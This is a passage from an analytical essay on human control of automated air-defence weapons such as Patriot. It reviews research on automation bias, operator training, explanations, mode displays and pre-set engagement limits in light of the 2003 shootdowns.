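All 11 ratings rose, six of them by a statistically significant amount. The rating for countering wrongly classified tracks, the skill most relevant to the 2003 shootdowns, narrowly missed significance. The six significant results are weak evidence that the course works, because the trial had no comparison group and people who have just spent two hours on a course may well feel that it helped. If the 11 ratings were independent and the course had no effect, there would also be a 43% chance of at least one appearing significant. A strict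 correction for this would require p to be below about 0.0045, and none of the results met that threshold.

The trial included no commissioned officers, although an officer typically makes the decision to fire. The course also scored soldiers on their choices, not their speed, so the results do not show how well they would choose during a ten-second countdown. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether the course improved decisions in operations.

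Soldiers' views of what they need are informative but may overlook some problems. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, asked 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by how much harm each could do to a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had an average rank of 6.9, where 8 was the most harmful. Poor awareness of the system's mode averaged 4.3, and automation bias averaged 3.0, the second-lowest score.

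Crews may have learned to manage automation bias since 2003, or people may rarely notice it in themselves. Warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists, ranked it as more harmful than others did. This slightly favors the second explanation, but the groups were too small to compare reliably. Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven kinds of training, but this study did not test them.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

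Hawley and colleagues wanted commanders to tell crews where the software makes mistakes and let them experience those mistakes in training, but they were not sure that even well-prepared operators could judge when to trust it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing failures works better than being warned about them.

In one experiment, 24 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students had full control, since they could check the diagnosis and manage the fault by hand. The experimenters told all of them that the aid might fail and that they should check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training.

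In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in training. This is a strong argument for giving missile crews such training, because the first failure they encounter in service could kill someone.

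But the benefit was narrow. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. About a fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the readings they needed to reject it. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarize, the aid instead gave students wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm.

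People therefore seem to learn to doubt the specific function they have seen fail. A Patriot crew might need to experience false tracks, wrong labels and missed missiles separately. The students also took the test on the same day as the training, so the experiment does not show whether they would stay vigilant through months without a machine failure.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in either novices or experts. That fits the students' response to the wrong diagnosis better than their response to the missed alarms. Training could still be worthwhile even if it only reduces the bias, since a crew that misses fewer errors is safer.

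Correcting people's trust may not improve their performance. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, studied 30 teams operating a simulated drone. Each team had two participants and a pilot they believed was a computer, though it was a researcher following a script. Trust held up better over time in teams that trained with a pilot that revealed its shortcomings, but these teams performed no better than teams with ordinary training. Teams that trained with a pilot that shared and requested information early went on to photograph targets faster and overcome more of the pilot's failures.

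These participants worked with the machine as a teammate and could not take over its job, so their position was somewhat closer to that of a crew with limited control. For a missile battery, the equivalent of the more successful training might be practicing calls to another unit about doubtful tracks until each one takes very little time. That could help a crew however much it trusted the software.

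*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback about an AI can fail: people's stated beliefs may not change, may change too little, or may change without affecting how much they rely on the AI. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) found that aviators' stated trust was not enough to predict how they used automation in a simulator. Questionnaires like the one used for the Patriot course are therefore a poor substitute for recording what soldiers do when the machine is wrong.

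### Explaining the machine's reasoning

An explanation might help an operator find an error that a label alone would hide. A screen that labels a track "missile" could add that the track's speed fits a missile but its altitude does not. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which making automation easier to understand greatly improved people's accuracy and moderately improved their speed, but also made them depend on the automation more.

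Greater dependence is a problem when the machine is wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI) (2026)* describes a study in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, whatever the explanation said. When the AI made mistakes, people performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

The timing of an explanation may matter too. Pharmer and colleagues had students steer a simulated ship away from collisions with advice from an aid that was right 87.5% of the time when a turn was necessary. The students had eight seconds after the advice appeared to pause the simulation and choose a turn, and they could ignore the aid. Students told beforehand which factors the aid considered followed its advice more often, and steered more safely, than students in an earlier experiment. In a second experiment, displaying the aid's confidence during the task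 brought no benefit.

The first result does not isolate the effect of the explanation, because the researchers had also changed the aid since the earlier experiment. It now considered the rules of right of way at sea, which may have made its advice easier to accept. But explaining a machine in advance has an advantage for a missile crew, because it uses none of the time the crew has for a veto.

Suppose that, in the earlier veto model, an on-screen explanation raises the share of errors operators notice from 60% to 75% but lengthens the average review from 12 to 16 seconds.

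| Veto window | Errors stopped without an explanation | Errors stopped with one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 20% | 20% |
| 10 seconds | 34% | 35% |
| 30 seconds | 55% | 63% |
| 60 seconds | 60% | 73% |

The explanation helps considerably when there is a minute to read it, but hardly at all when there are ten seconds.

Questions may work better than explanations. In the experiment in *Engaging with AI (2025)*, reflective questions from the AI significantly improved people's ability to follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, while explanations did not. People still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. *Adjust for Trust (2025)* proposes that when people's trust in the AI is high, they should be given reasons it may be wrong, and cites earlier studies in which such reasons reduced over-reliance. These methods would suit an officer who has several minutes to review a target, but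 during a short countdown, reading a question could use up the time needed to answer it.

### More control points, clearer modes and adaptive automation

Designers can give operators more points at which to influence an engagement. A battery's crew might be able to correct a track's classification, then choose whether to assign a missile to it, then approve the launch. These steps give the crew more chances to catch an error, but only if they have a reason to look and new information to judge by. Otherwise they may approve each step without checking, as many of the airline pilots and defibrillator users did. The standby step that commanders added in 2003 failed when an officer released the launchers without realizing that they would fire.

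That officer's mistake is a reason to show the current mode clearly. A useful display would show both the name of the setting and what the machine is going to do, such as "will fire at ballistic missiles as soon as a launcher is ready", because the word "automatic" is easy to overlook and doesn't describe the danger. Designers can also use senses other than sight. In 1999 Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter found that pilots in a simulator detected unexpected mode changes more often, and faster, when they felt a vibration than when they had only a visual display. But a signal that marks changes might not have helped in 2003, because the batteries had been in automatic mode all along and the officer needed a reminder of the mode when giving the order.

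Adaptive automation changes how much it does according to the operator's workload or performance. It could take over routine tracks during a raid and return some during a quiet watch to keep the operator involved. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested returning work to people. Their volunteers monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks in a flight simulator. Those who took over the engine task for ten minutes partway through later detected more automation failures than those whose engine task stayed automated.

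This result is encouraging for long watches, but returning work to a crew in the middle of a raid could overload them. People may also lose track of the automation's level if it changes on its own. USAARL suggests that prompts that respond to workload may help, and these would avoid switching control back and forth.

The 1996 experiment is also relevant to whether Patriot trainees need to learn air defense with less automation first, a question Hawley and colleagues raised. In his 2025 thesis, summarized in Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*, Michael Brode recommends training operators both with and without automation so that they know when to override it and can manage if it fails.

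### Limits set before the machine starts

A commander can also decide in advance where, when and at what a weapon may fire. For example, the commander might let a battery fire automatically only at ballistic missiles in airspace closed to friendly aircraft, and only for the next 30 minutes. Any other shot would need approval.

Limits on where and when a system may fire automatically can greatly reduce the number of friendly aircraft at risk. The earlier illustration produced about four false alarms in 41,000 friendly flights. If only 5% of those flights passed through the area while automatic fire was allowed, they would be expected to produce about 0.2 false alarms. The crew would have to judge the other false alarms, along with any real missiles that arrived outside the limits. A commander who drew the limits too tightly would leave the crew with missiles it had no time to assess.

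A limit also gives little protection if it depends on the machine's classification of targets. Restricting automatic fire to ballistic missiles, as in 2003, does not help when the system generates a false missile track. Closing an area to friendly aircraft protects them even if the software mislabels a track, provided that pilots know about the closure and stay out.

Auto-GCAS, the ground-avoidance system on fighter jets, provides the best operational evidence for setting conditions in advance, but its task is easier than keeping a weapon within limits. Whoever sets a weapon's limits has to anticipate where people will go, and someone has to update those limits when a flight changes its route.

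### Control during the action or before it

Hawley and Mares argue that soldiers, not the automated system, must make the final decision in air and missile defense. Brode also wants a person in the loop to complete the kill chain. The best argument for this is that nobody can foresee every failure. The crew that saved a Boeing 737 MAX without knowing what was wrong could not have relied on limits set before takeoff. Copenhagen's emergency dispatchers also avoided many needless ambulance trips by overruling false alerts. The crew and the dispatchers both had evidence beyond the machine's output and enough time to use it.

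Critics of this position reply that a person who cannot judge an engagement in time will delay it without making it safer, and may then take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Army board's recommendation to reprimand the tactical director in 2003 is arguably an example, although he had some power to prevent the death. The critics want people to exercise control earlier, when they test the weapon, decide whether to use it and set its limits.

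They can also point to how often people misjudge targets. CNA (2018), a US military research organization, reports that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. This is good evidence that a human decision does not guarantee safety. But the figure is a share of casualties rather than of all decisions to fire, so it does not show how often troops misjudge targets, or that a machine would have made fewer mistakes.

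Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that autonomy is most useful when decisions must be made very quickly or communications have failed. In those conditions, however, AI is most fragile, operators are most prone to automation bias and no human can step in if the system fails. Commanders cannot solve this by adding a veto, and they may not know enough about how the software will behave to set safe limits. The safest form of control may then be not to use the weapon.

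The time available and the quality of the evidence determine which argument applies to a task:

| Task | Time to judge | Control that the evidence favors |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling a jet away from the ground | Too little for a pilot to react | Conditions set beforehand |
| Stopping ballistic missiles in airspace closed to friendly aircraft | Often seconds | Limits set beforehand, with a crew able to suspend automatic fire |
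| Engaging a possible hostile aircraft | Sometimes a minute or more | A decision during the action, if the crew can check the track independently |
| Approving a planned strike | Minutes to days | A decision for each target, with time and sources to check it |
| Dealing with an unforeseen malfunction | Varies | The ability to shut the system down |

Only the first row is based on long operational experience with the recommended arrangement. The others are inferred from simulations, accidents and arithmetic. The two kinds of control can also support each other. After the Tornado shootdown, for instance, commanders had ten days before Lieutenant White's death in which they could have narrowed the conditions for automatic fire.

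A force also exercises control beforehand by choosing how quickly to adopt a system. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, written by two serving officers and a researcher, recommends introducing AI gradually in training before certifying it fully, and monitoring the operators as well as the machine. This is advice, not a test result, but following it could show a force how its own crews respond to errors. The force could run the same simulated raids with some crews holding a veto and others setting limits beforehand, then count how many friendly aircraft and defended sites each group lost.
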